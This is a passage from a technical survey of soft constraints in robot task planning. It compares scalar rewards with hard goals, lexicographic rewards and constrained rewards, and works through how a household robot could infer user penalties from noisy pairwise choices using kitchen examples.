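When penalties are added only at the end of a plan, broken constraints affect the search late. Wright and colleagues tried adding the penalty as soon as an automaton enters a bad position and subtracting it if the automaton recovers. This keeps the ranking of plans, but the subtraction is a negative cost, which few planners accept. When they shifted the costs to avoid negative numbers, the penalty was added again at every step for which a constraint remained unsatisfied. If the user would like the drawer open at some point, with a penalty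 of 3, a plan that opens it at the eleventh step would first accumulate roughly 30 points. As a result, the plan with the lowest total cost is often the shortest one.

### Start times and late deliveries

So far, whether a plan meets a constraint has depended only on the order of its actions. When actions take different lengths of time and can overlap, their start times matter too. Say a kettle takes four minutes and a toaster two, and the user would rather not have both on at once because the lights dim. Running them together takes four minutes, and running them one after the other takes six. If the penalty is 1 for each minute and 3 for dimming the lights, the total is 7 for running them together and 6 for running them one after the other, so the robot should choose the slower plan.

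*Temporal Planning with Preferences and Time-Dependent Continuous Costs* (Benton, Coles and Coles, 2012) presents a planner called OPTIC for problems of this kind. OPTIC tracks the soft constraints with automata and leaves the order of actions open where it can. It adds dummy steps to the plan where a constraint needs checking. It then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the step times that give the lowest total cost. In this program, a variable for each constraint is set to 0 or 1 to show whether the plan breaks it. The check is pessimistic, since it can count a constraint as broken when the timing satisfies it.

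OPTIC also allows penalties that grow with lateness, unlike the all-or-nothing penalties of PDDL3. Benton and colleagues point out that an all-or-nothing penalty suits someone catching a ferry but not a shop waiting for a delivery. In OPTIC, the designer can set when the penalty starts to rise and when it reaches its maximum. If the user would like the apple by minute 5, and the penalty rises steadily from then to its maximum of 6 at minute 11, serving the apple at minute 8 incurs a penalty of 3.

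Benton and colleagues compared these slopes with PDDL3 approximations that used 3, 5 or 10 separate deadlines. The slopes gave consistently good plans only when the search started by requiring large improvements over the best plan so far, then gradually accepted smaller ones. Without this requirement, OPTIC kept so many slightly better candidates that it risked running out of memory, and in one set of problems the three-deadline approximation produced better plans.

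### What makes many soft constraints hard

Each soft constraint doubles the number of combinations that a plan might satisfy. Three constraints give eight combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The planner doesn't have to plan for each combination separately, but to prove that a plan is the best, it has to show that no plan can satisfy a better one.

The records also enlarge the search, because two moments with every object in the same place are now different states if the apple came first in one and the plate in the other. Wright and colleagues note that, for complicated formulas, the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the usual PDDL3 operators, such as the one for "fruit first", need only a few positions.

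Planners also spend time and memory on grounding, which means copying each general rule for every object it could apply to. A wish about each door or tourist can become a long list of constraints. OPTIC ran out of memory at this stage on the larger storage problems of the 2006 competition and solved 16 of the 20. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), which compiles constraints for robots that plan tasks and motions together, also found that grounding was the main bottleneck. Its compilation added only about 30 to 80 milliseconds per constraint, with up to 128 constraints. However, these were hard constraints, so the planner never had to choose which ones to break.

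Wright and colleagues made easier versions of competition problems by keeping random samples of the soft constraints, from 1% upwards. Using the most successful of three cost estimates, a planner that guarantees the best plan still solved only 10% to 39% of them, depending on the type of problem. The researchers attribute this to the hard goals, which were difficult to reach optimally even without the soft constraints. The kitchen problem is far smaller, with a few objects and plans of about ten actions.

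Several soft constraints can share one flag, which saves effort but can miss some violations. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) uses a shared flag when planning the order of changes to computer networks. If a change breaks a preferred order, the flag goes up, and the planner must take a penalty of 100 before making another change. With one random preference, the planner was slightly slower than without it, but still finished most problems within 100 seconds. However, a single change that breaks two preferences is penalized only once. In the code as printed, a plan that breaks a preference with its last change gets no penalty, because it has already reached the goal. Giving each constraint its own dummy goal, as in Keyder and Geffner's method, avoids both problems.

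### When the task itself is impossible

A robot may be unable to complete the task even after giving up every soft constraint. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) lets the user say in advance which changes to the task would be acceptable and how bad each would be. In its example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, the user would accept bread from a local bakery (penalty 5), ice cream from a nearby shop (penalty 7) or no ice cream at all (penalty 12). These options include substitutes, whereas `forgo` only allows a goal to be dropped.

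Kamale and colleagues' planner combines an automaton for the task with another for the permitted changes. It then uses A* to search for the route with the lowest sum of travel cost and penalties. A* always continues from the option with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost, and it finds the best route if the estimate is never too high. The planner estimates the remaining cost by multiplying the combined automaton's distance from completing the task by a factor γ. A larger γ makes the search faster but can make the estimate too high, in which case A* may miss the best route.

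They tested this on a New York road network with 378,040 locations and compared it with a search that uses no estimate and always finds the best route. The table gives the results for three sets of errands with permitted changes.

| Errands | No estimate | Smaller γ | Larger γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stops in a fixed order | 147 s | 114 s, no extra cost | not tested |
| A choice between two groups of stops | 234 s | 68 s, 0.1% extra cost | 45 s, 32% extra cost |
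| A long list, partly in order | 2,957 s | 521 s, 21% extra cost | 270 s, 21% extra cost |

In a separate test on a 100-by-100 grid, the cost stayed within about 1.5 times the best possible as γ rose from 0 to 30,000. This is a measurement on one task, not a proven limit.

When a fast search returns a plan with a higher total cost than necessary, part of the excess can come from penalties for departing from the user's preferences. In a small example with a missing location, the user would accept one substitute at a penalty of 3 and another at a penalty of 5. In one of two layouts, the fast search took about 92% less time but picked the substitute with the higher penalty, and the total cost was 16 higher than necessary.

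The New York results also provide little evidence of how well the method follows a user's ranking. The penalties were 3 and 5, while route lengths ranged from about 20,000 to 95,000, and the planner added penalties to lengths without rescaling either. A slightly shorter drive would outweigh either penalty, so the user's ranking could affect the choice only between routes of almost equal length.

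## Soft constraints compared with a single scalar reward

A planner with soft constraints and a robot that maximises a scalar reward both optimise a single number. The planner minimises the sum of action costs and penalties, but it considers only plans that complete the task, whereas a scalar reward treats completing the task as one more term in the sum. Narcomey and colleagues object that such a sum confounds required conduct with desired conduct. This is true of some scalar rewards but not all, and depends largely on whether the robot can predict the results of its actions.

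### The case against one number

Narcomey and colleagues make the claim in a sentence, but it rests on several premises:

1. Some conduct is required and some is only desired.
2. No amount of desired conduct makes up for leaving out something required.
3. A scalar reward adds the two together, so enough desired conduct can make up for a failure in the task.
4. A robot that maximises the reward will therefore sometimes leave a task unfinished when it could have finished it.

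Suppose the robot has to put a plate, a bowl and an apple on the table. The plate and the bowl are on the worktop, but the apple is in a drawer inside a fridge inside a pantry, so the robot has to open three doors to reach it. The user dislikes the noise of doors. The designer gives the robot 1 point for each item it places and subtracts 0.4 points for each door it opens.

| | Items placed | Doors opened | Reward |
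|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the apple | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fetch the apple | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

The robot leaves the apple, because fetching it earns 1 point and loses 1.2. A planner with the hard goal "plate, bowl and apple on the table" would reject that plan as invalid. It would have the robot fetch the apple and use the door penalty only to avoid opening a fourth door.

The designer could raise the reward for each item to 1.3. The robot would then fetch the apple, because fetching it scores 2.7 points and leaving it scores 2.6. But if the apple were behind four doors, fetching it would score only 2.3, and the robot would leave it again. The designer chose a bad weight in both cases. The example counts against scalar rewards in general only if no good weight exists.

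### A large enough weight

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, in *Reward is Enough*, argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, dispute that this is sufficient, and recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Applied to the kitchen, the reply is that a PDDL3 metric is already a single number, and that the designer can add the task to it with a very large weight M:

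score = M × (1 if the plan completes the task, otherwise 0) − total penalty

Let P be the largest total penalty that any plan can have. If M, the weight on completing the task, is greater than P, every plan that completes the task scores above 0 and every other plan scores 0 or less. The plans that complete the task all get the same M, so their scores differ only by their penalties. The best plan is therefore the one that a planner with a hard goal would return. With penalties of 6 for serving the fruit late, 4 for leaving doors open and 3 for opening the drawer, P is 13, so a weight of 14 is enough as long as the metric doesn't also include time.

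This argument is sound if the robot knows exactly what each action will do and the total penalty has an upper limit. Then a hard goal and a large weight differ only when the task is impossible. In that case, a planner with a hard goal reports that no plan exists, while one with a large weight returns the plan with the lowest penalty, which may be to do nothing.

If the planner counts the penalty every time the robot performs an action, the total has no upper limit, because the robot could open and shut the same door forever. If setting the table has a weight of 14 and each door opening has a penalty of 0.4, a plan that sets the table but opens doors 36 times scores −0.4, which is worse than doing nothing. For any weight the designer picks, a plan with enough door openings scores below zero, so no weight ranks every plan correctly.

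If the designer needs only the best plan to be right, M can be smaller. It has to exceed the lowest penalty of any plan that completes the task, which is 1.2 in the kitchen with three doors. The designer has to know this penalty before the robot plans, and for every kitchen it will work in. With a hard goal, the designer doesn't need to know it. The penalty has a guaranteed upper bound, because the lowest-penalty plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, but the bound is too large to be practical. Twenty true-or-false facts allow about a million states, which would put M above 400,000.

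Another repair is to compress the penalties. If p is the total penalty, p/(1 + p) is always less than 1 and still ranks plans in the same order, so a weight of 1 is enough. Gerevini and Long's formula for time uses the same idea. Compression suits a planner, which scores whole plans, but not a robot that learns from a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two such rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, whereas compression changes the totals in other ways. The proof assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, which is nearly always true in practice.

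Discounting caps the total penalty, but it also shrinks the bonus for finishing. If γ is 0.99, a bonus that arrives after 200 steps is reduced to 13% of its original value.

The designer could instead compute the compressed score at the end of the task and give it as a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that with rewards like this, the robot gets no feedback until the end, which slows learning, and it may need a running total of its penalties as part of the state to choose well along the way.

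### When the robot might fail

Real robots drop things, so suppose the robot can carry the dishes quietly, normally or loudly, and that it drops fewer of them the louder it is.

| Way of carrying | Chance of completing the task | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 89% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 |
| Loud | 99.1% | 6 |

The expected score of each way of carrying is M times its chance of success, minus its penalty. The quiet way scores highest when M is below 10, the ordinary way when M is between 10 and 5,000, and the loud way when M is above 5,000. The largest penalty is 6, so a weight of M = 7 would have been enough if every way of carrying always worked. Here, a weight of 7 selects the quiet way, which leaves the table unset about one time in nine.

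The weight M now determines how much risk the robot accepts. Under this score, the robot would accept an extra chance of failure of up to c/M to avoid a penalty of c. With the weight of 14 from the earlier kitchen, it would accept a 43% chance of not setting the table at all in order to serve the fruit first. To lower that to one in a thousand, the designer would need a weight of 6,000.

If the user would accept no extra risk, no finite weight is safe in every kitchen, because the gap between two policies' success rates can be arbitrarily small. In a known kitchen with a finite number of policies, there is a smallest gap and a finite weight that covers it, but finding that weight requires accurate success rates for every policy.

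Few people would hold that nothing makes up for a failed task when the task only involves a bowl and an apple. Most would accept a one-in-a-million chance of an unset table in exchange for a quiet evening, and a finite weight represents that attitude better than an absolute priority does. That premise is much more plausible when failure means hurting someone.

### Setting a minimum success rate

If certainty is out of reach, the designer can ask for a minimum success rate instead. The standard model for this is a constrained Markov decision process, which has several reward functions r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. Writing V(r) for the expected total of a reward r under a policy, the robot has to

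maximise V(r₀) subject to V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

where each θᵢ is a threshold. In the kitchen, r₀ could be the noise penalty with a minus sign, and r₁ could be 1 for completing the task, with a threshold of 0.94.

The quiet way then fails the requirement and the ordinary way more than meets it. The best policy is to toss a coin between them, which succeeds exactly 94% of the time with an average noise penalty of 0.5. No weight makes the robot prefer this policy to all others. With a weight below 10, it always carries quietly, and with a weight above 10, it always carries the ordinary way. At exactly 10, the two ways score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the requirement.

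Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right weights would solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't choose actions at random, but a constrained one may not. In his two-state example, the right amount of randomness also depends on how likely the robot is to start in each state, so there may be no single memoryless policy that is best for every starting point.

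He doesn't rule out scalar methods here. A robot can learn with a weighted sum while a second process adjusts the weights, raising them when the robot falls short of a threshold and lowering them when it does better than required. In a small simulation with one state and two actions, this settled on the right policy when the weights changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster than the weights, the setup he found in nearly all the papers that use this approach, the policy kept swinging between extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that changing the weights faster always works.

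Szepesvári also concedes that random behaviour is hard to justify in many applications, because it makes a system harder to explain and to hold to account. A household may not want a robot that chooses at random how to carry the bowls. If the designer rules out randomness, the best acceptable choice in this kitchen is the ordinary way, and any weight between 10 and 5,000 would also have produced that choice. However, without randomness, checking whether any policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

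### Ranking every policy

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered three ways for a designer to specify the wanted behaviour: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples can be restated with crockery. The user wants a plate and a bowl in different colours, and the robot can choose red or blue for each. Suppose the reward for the bowl can't depend on the colour of the plate. The two mixed sets (red plate with blue bowl, and blue plate with red bowl) should each earn the highest possible total, T. Together they use each of the four items once, so the four items' rewards add up to 2T. The two matching sets also use each item once, so their totals add up to 2T as well. Neither can be more than T, so both must equal T. Any such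 reward that makes the mixed sets optimal therefore makes the matching sets optimal too.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards with thresholds can solve this problem. One reward could count red items and another blue items, with a threshold of 1 on each. The paper proves that such thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one.

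But the crockery example has more to do with memory than with the number of rewards. If the state records which plate is on the table, a single reward function can reward the blue bowl only when the plate is red. The facts in a planning problem already record the plate, and the planners that handle "fruit first" add similar records. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that a reward machine, which is a scalar reward with a small automaton attached, can express this ranking. Linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on trajectories, can express it too, and PDDL3's operators are based on that logic. But an ordinary Markov reward can express some rankings that linear temporal logic can't.

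Skalse and Abate's result is harder to avoid by adding memory. They grant that some Markov reward can make any given deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. But a robot in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so they also require the reward to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

Under this stricter test, they prove that a single reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. Two common rules therefore fail, except in degenerate cases:

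- **Strict priority.** The robot maximises one reward and uses the next only to break ties. A single reward can do this only if the lower rewards make no difference, for example because they always rank policies in the same way as the top one.
- **A threshold.** The robot maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum. A single reward can do this only if every policy meets the minimum, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies identically.

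The kitchen example shows why strict priority fails. A robot that nearly always carries loudly and occasionally carries quietly can have a success rate slightly above the ordinary way's, with a noise penalty of almost 6. Strict priority ranks this mixture above the ordinary way however small the difference in success rate, whereas any finite weight ranks it below once the difference is small enough.

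These results cover every policy, including ones that choose actions at random, so they don't contradict the large-weight argument for a planner that compares fixed plans with known outcomes. They also don't show how much harm the wrong ranking does. Skalse and Abate leave open how badly a robot could perform if a designer used a scalar reward as an approximation.

They also identify a type of wish that depends on what the robot could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states that allow this and reward the robot accordingly, but in general no single reward works in every environment. PDDL3's six operators cannot express such a wish either, because they also describe only what happens along one trajectory.

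### The role of continuity

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a user's preferences must be like for a scalar reward to represent them. The reward hypothesis, due to Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal can account for all goals and purposes. They consider preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite record of what the robot observed and did. Such preferences fit a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

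- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the user prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a user who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
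- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The crockery user's preferences break the last axiom, because which bowl is better depends on whether the plate before it was red or blue. A minimum success rate breaks independence. In the kitchen with the 94% requirement, let B be quiet carrying, C ordinary carrying, and A a coin toss between the two. A is better than B, because B fails the requirement. If each is mixed equally with C, the mixture with A succeeds 96.5% of the time, with a noise penalty of 0.75, and the mixture with B succeeds 94% of the time, with a penalty of 0.5. Both mixtures meet the requirement and the second is quieter, so the preference reverses. Continuity fails too, because A only just meets the requirement, and mixing in any chance of B would take it below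 94%.

Strict priority for the task violates only the continuity axiom. Suppose the table can be set exactly as the user likes, set with the fruit served late, or left unset. Continuity requires that the user would accept some nonzero chance of an unset table to get the fruit on time. A finite weight always implies such a chance, such as the 43% above, but a user who puts the task strictly first would accept none.

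*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem for users of this kind. Hausner proved that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, still fit a form of expected utility. The utility is a list of numbers, and the user compares the lists in lexicographic order.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it, and if continuity holds among the other outcomes. The bad outcome has the utility (−1, 0), and any other outcome has (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The first number in a gamble's expected utility is the negative of the probability of the bad outcome. The robot therefore prefers the gamble with the lower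 probability of the bad outcome, and compares comfort only if the probabilities are equal.

They also extend the theorem to sequential decisions, which gives a lexicographic Markov decision process. Some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state, a property that constrained processes lose. They attribute the difference to thresholds violating independence, which strict priority satisfies. Their proof requires a finite problem in which the robot discounts every number on the list, so it doesn't directly cover a list whose first number is the undiscounted probability of success.

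Continuity is an axiom about gambles. In an ordinary task planner, every action has a known result, so the robot never has to choose between a certain outcome and a risky one, and a large weight is enough. For a robot that sometimes drops bowls, the designer has to decide whether the user would accept any risk to the task for the sake of comfort. If the user would, a scalar reward with the right weight is a faithful model; otherwise, the robot needs two numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that wishes that can't be traded off may be less common in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

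### What it costs to separate the goal

Someone has to decide what belongs in the goal, and that decision can be wrong. Leaving the apple in the pantry was a mistake only if the user needed the apple. If the user would have been content with an empty fruit bowl and a quiet house, the scalar reward gave the better result, and the hard goal would have made the robot open three noisy doors unnecessarily.

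If getting the apple is part of the goal, no soft constraint can outweigh it. The planner would fetch the apple even if that meant opening 300 doors or passing a sleeping baby. When outcomes are uncertain, a robot that puts the task strictly first would carry the dishes loudly every evening, at a penalty of 6, to gain one extra success in a thousand. A robot using a scalar reward that gives the task a weight of 100 would carry them the ordinary way, as most people probably would.

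A reward function can also subtract points in proportion to how loud a door is. In PDDL3, a soft constraint is either met or broken, so a planner's designer has to write several overlapping constraints to approximate this, which makes the search larger.

Moving the task out of the sum leaves all the wishes in it, and someone still has to weigh them against each other. Narcomey and colleagues describe a kitchen where everything starts open, and the user wants the doors closed but also wants the robot to operate as few of them as possible. The robot can't satisfy both wishes, and the penalties for violating them determine which one it gives up. The researchers fixed these penalties instead of learning them, so that every type of preference mattered equally, an assumption that many users wouldn't share.

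The mathematical limits of weighted sums also apply to the user's wishes. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some compromises are not optimal under any set of weights. For example, if the user dislikes both noise and delay, a plan with a moderate amount of each may not be optimal however the two are weighted.

| Plan | Noisy actions | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
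| Balanced | 6 | 6 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always has a total penalty of 6. At least one weight must be a half or less, so either the fast plan or the gentle plan has a penalty of 5 or less. The planner therefore never chooses the balanced plan, even for a user who can't stand ten of anything. Bienvenu and colleagues' rule of scoring a plan by its worse side would choose it. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside special cases, no single Markov reward can reproduce a rule of this kind either.

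### Reuse and readability

The main practical advantage of a separate goal is that the designer can change it without changing the wishes. If the user asks the robot to load the dishwasher instead of setting the table, the designer replaces the goal and keeps the penalties for noise and open doors. With a scalar reward, the designer would also have to check that the weight on the new task still exceeds the penalties it might incur, since loading a dishwasher may mean opening more doors. The penalties carry over only if the user feels the same way about noise and open doors during both jobs. Someone who minds an open fridge during dinner may not care about it while the robot is clearing up.

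Some of this flexibility comes from planning rather than from separation. A planner makes a new plan whenever the metric changes, even if the metric includes a weight for the task, but a robot that learned a policy from a fixed scalar reward has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because people's preferences change. They recommend giving the robot each reward separately, so that it can learn good policies for many possible weightings in advance. This takes more computation, which grows with the number of objectives, and the methods are less mature. Planning requires somebody to write down the facts and actions, which a learning robot may not need.

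Keeping the task separate from the penalties also suits choice questions, because the robot can learn about the penalties from the answers but not about how much the task matters. Both trajectories in a question complete the task, so the weight M adds the same amount to both scores and does not affect which one the user should prefer. Even with a scalar reward, the penalties would come from the answers and the designer would have to set M some other way.

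A plan with named constraints is also easier to explain. The robot can report that it set the table and shut every door but served the fruit late, at a penalty of 6. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a robot explaining that it went left because this took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. A robot that has only received the total can't extract such a comparison from it. Narcomey and colleagues also describe planning as easier to interpret than a neural network policy, but they leave explanations to future work. Neither group reports testing whether users understand such robots better.

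Readability depends on keeping the parts separate and named, which a designer can do without a hard goal. For example, a program could print each term of the *Habitat 2.0* reward next to the total. This is not possible when a neural network learns the whole reward from a person's choices and outputs only the total.

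## What a user's choice between two behaviours reveals

To work out a user's penalties from choices, a robot needs a model of how people choose. Researchers usually assume that people make mistakes, and that they make more of them when the two plans are almost equally good. Under the simplest model, in which the user always picks the plan with the lower total penalty, one careless answer would permanently rule out the user's true penalties.

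### The noisy choice model

Narcomey and colleagues simulate users whose probability of choosing a trajectory ξ falls exponentially with its cost:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−β × cost(ξ))

The cost is the total penalty for the wishes that ξ breaks, and β sets how reliable the answers are. For a choice between plans A and B, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost(B) − cost(A)))).

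The table gives the chance that the user picks the better plan.

| Cost gap | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | over 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). Robotics papers often call people who choose this way "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational".

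In this model, the chance that a user picks the lower-cost behaviour depends only on the difference between the two costs. A choice between costs of 0 and 1 is therefore as reliable as one between 20 and 21, although a user would probably notice the difference between no open doors and one more easily than the difference between 20 and 21.

### Updating the robot's beliefs

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to four possibilities: the user wants only the doors closed at the end, only the fruit served first, both, or neither. Each broken wish has a penalty of 1, nothing else matters, and β is 1. The robot shows the user the tidy plan, which does both, and the quick plan, which does neither. The user picks the tidy plan.

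Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its belief in each candidate by the chance that the user would have given that answer if the candidate were correct. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Candidate wants | Belief before | Cost of tidy plan | Cost of quick plan | Chance of picking the tidy plan | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors closed | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
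| Fruit first | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The user could have given this answer because they want the doors closed or because they want the fruit first, so the robot has learned very little. The probability it assigns to each wish has risen only from 0.50 to 0.57.

The robot can separate the wishes by offering two new plans that each satisfy only one of them. In one, it serves the dishes first and shuts every door. In the other, it serves the fruit first and leaves doors open. Suppose the user picks the plan with the closed doors.

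| Candidate wants | Belief before | Chance of picking closed doors | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors closed | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Fruit first | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The robot now has reason to think that the doors matter more than the fruit. Its beliefs in "both" and "neither" haven't changed, because a user of either type would find the two plans equally good and choose at random. To learn more about these two possibilities, the robot needs a pair of plans that differ in only one respect, such as two fruit-first plans, one with the doors closed and one with them open. If the user chooses closed doors again, the robot's belief that the user wants them closed reaches 0.76.

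With β at 10, the same three answers would have brought the probability to 0.92. It would not reach 1 because someone who wants neither thing picks the closed doors half the time by chance.

Assuming too high a β is risky when the user slips. After two answers, a robot that assumes β = 10 believes with probability 0.86 that the user wants the doors closed. If the user then picks the open doors by mistake in the third question, that probability drops below 0.001. A user whose true β is 1 would make this slip 27% of the time. A robot that correctly assumes β = 1 would only lower its probability from 0.69 to 0.54, and later answers could easily restore it.

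The calculation also assumes that, given what the user wants, each answer is independent of the others. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The assumption fails if the robot repeats a question and the user gives the earlier answer from memory, because the robot then counts the same information twice.

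With four candidates, the robot can update a short list. If the penalties can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates, so Bıyık and colleagues approximate the belief with random samples. Narcomey and colleagues instead train a neural network to make the inference.

### What more answers cannot settle

Suppose that in every question, one plan has closed doors and early fruit and the other has neither. The user's choices then depend only on the sum of the two penalties. Users with penalties of 2 for the doors and 0 for the fruit, 1 for each, or 0 for the doors and 2 for the fruit would all pick the first plan 88% of the time at β = 1, so the robot couldn't tell them apart however many questions they answered.

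*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general definition of this problem. It puts two reward functions in the same group if they would produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learning program can find only the right group, not the right function within it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out these groups for several kinds of data, including comparisons of trajectories, and analyses how much the ambiguity affects what the robot does afterwards. In the kitchen, the ambiguity does no harm as long as closed doors and early fruit always go together. It matters when a latch breaks or time is short and the robot can satisfy only one of the wishes.

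A designer can easily miss that if both plans in every question have the same number of actions, the penalty per action cancels out and the robot can't learn how much the user minds waiting. Knox and colleagues show that when a robot learns a whole reward function from short clips of equal length, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices but can reverse the best behaviour. For example, changing a loss of one point per step to a gain of one point can make a robot that hurried to the goal avoid it to keep collecting points. A hard goal would stop the robot from avoiding the table altogether, but a robot rewarded for taking longer would still take as long as it could.

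#### The scale of the penalties

The choice probabilities depend on β multiplied by the cost gap, so the robot can't learn the two separately. A user who picks the closed doors 73% of the time may have a penalty of 1 and a β of 1, or a penalty of 2 and a β of 0.5, which would mean they care more but answer less carefully. Narcomey and colleagues describe β = 1 as a typical noise level, but for the same reason that figure means little without the size of the penalties. Knox and colleagues leave β out of their formula because changing it has the same effect as rescaling the reward.

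If the robot learns every penalty from the same answers, a wrong scale is harmless, because multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But suppose the designer has fixed the time penalty at 1 per minute, and the true penalties are 6 for late fruit, 4 for open doors and 3 for opening the drawer, as in the earlier metric. If the user's β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, it will infer penalties of 3, 2 and 1.5. The tidy plan then totals 13.5 and the quick plan 13, so the robot picks the quick plan. With the true penalties, the tidy plan is better, totalling 15 against 18 for the quick plan.

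A user's mistakes help the robot learn the ratio between penalties. If a user picks closed doors over open ones 73% of the time and early fruit over late fruit 95% of the time, the fruit penalty is about three times the door penalty, whatever β is. A user who never made mistakes would pick closed doors and early fruit every time, which would reveal nothing about the ratio. To find it, the robot would have to ask the user to trade one wish against the other. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a similar result for people who act instead of answering questions. In some situations, a perfectly rational person acts the same way whatever they want, while a noisily rational person's error rates reveal exactly what they want.

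Knox and colleagues give an example where error-free choices don't reveal whether a risk is worth taking. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A user who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. This problem arises for a robot that sometimes drops bowls, but not for a planner whose actions have known results, because a correct ranking of all the valid plans is then enough to find the best one.

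#### Soft or absolute

Choices also can't easily show whether a wish is soft or absolute. Suppose a user wants the drawer left shut because a baby is asleep beside it. If the penalty is 10 and β is 1, this user would choose a plan that opens the drawer over an otherwise equal plan that leaves it shut about once in 22,000 questions. Someone for whom the drawer is completely off limits would never choose to open it, but no household will answer enough questions to reveal the difference.

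The robot could instead ask about a harder case, such as whether to open the drawer or leave the table without a bowl. If the user would open the drawer, the wish is soft. If not, the answer shows only that keeping the drawer quiet matters more to the user than having a bowl, and the user might still open it for something more important. Narcomey and colleagues' robot can't ask this question because it shows only trajectories that complete the task, so their experiments don't test whether a robot could discover the boundary.

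### When the user has no preference

If the user can answer that neither plan is better, the robot needs a rule for using that answer, because the formula for two plans assigns it no probability. Knox and colleagues count it as half a choice for each plan, which favours penalties that make the two plans' costs equal.

Bıyık and colleagues model the answer directly, using a number δ for the smallest difference that the user can perceive. In terms of costs,

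P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + cost(A) − cost(B)))

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(user picks A) × P(user picks B).

When δ is 0, the user never gives this answer and the formula is the ordinary one with β = 1. In their experiments δ is 1, which gives these chances:

| Cost gap | Picks the better plan | Picks the worse plan | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
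| 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

An "about equal" answer is most useful when a forced choice would not settle what the user wants. When the robot asks the user to compare closed doors with early fruit, people who want both or neither are more likely to give this answer than people who want only one. The effect is modest at this noise level. If the user has already picked the tidy plan over the quick one, the answer raises the robot's belief that the user wants both from 0.37 to 0.40, and that the user wants neither from 0.13 to 0.15.

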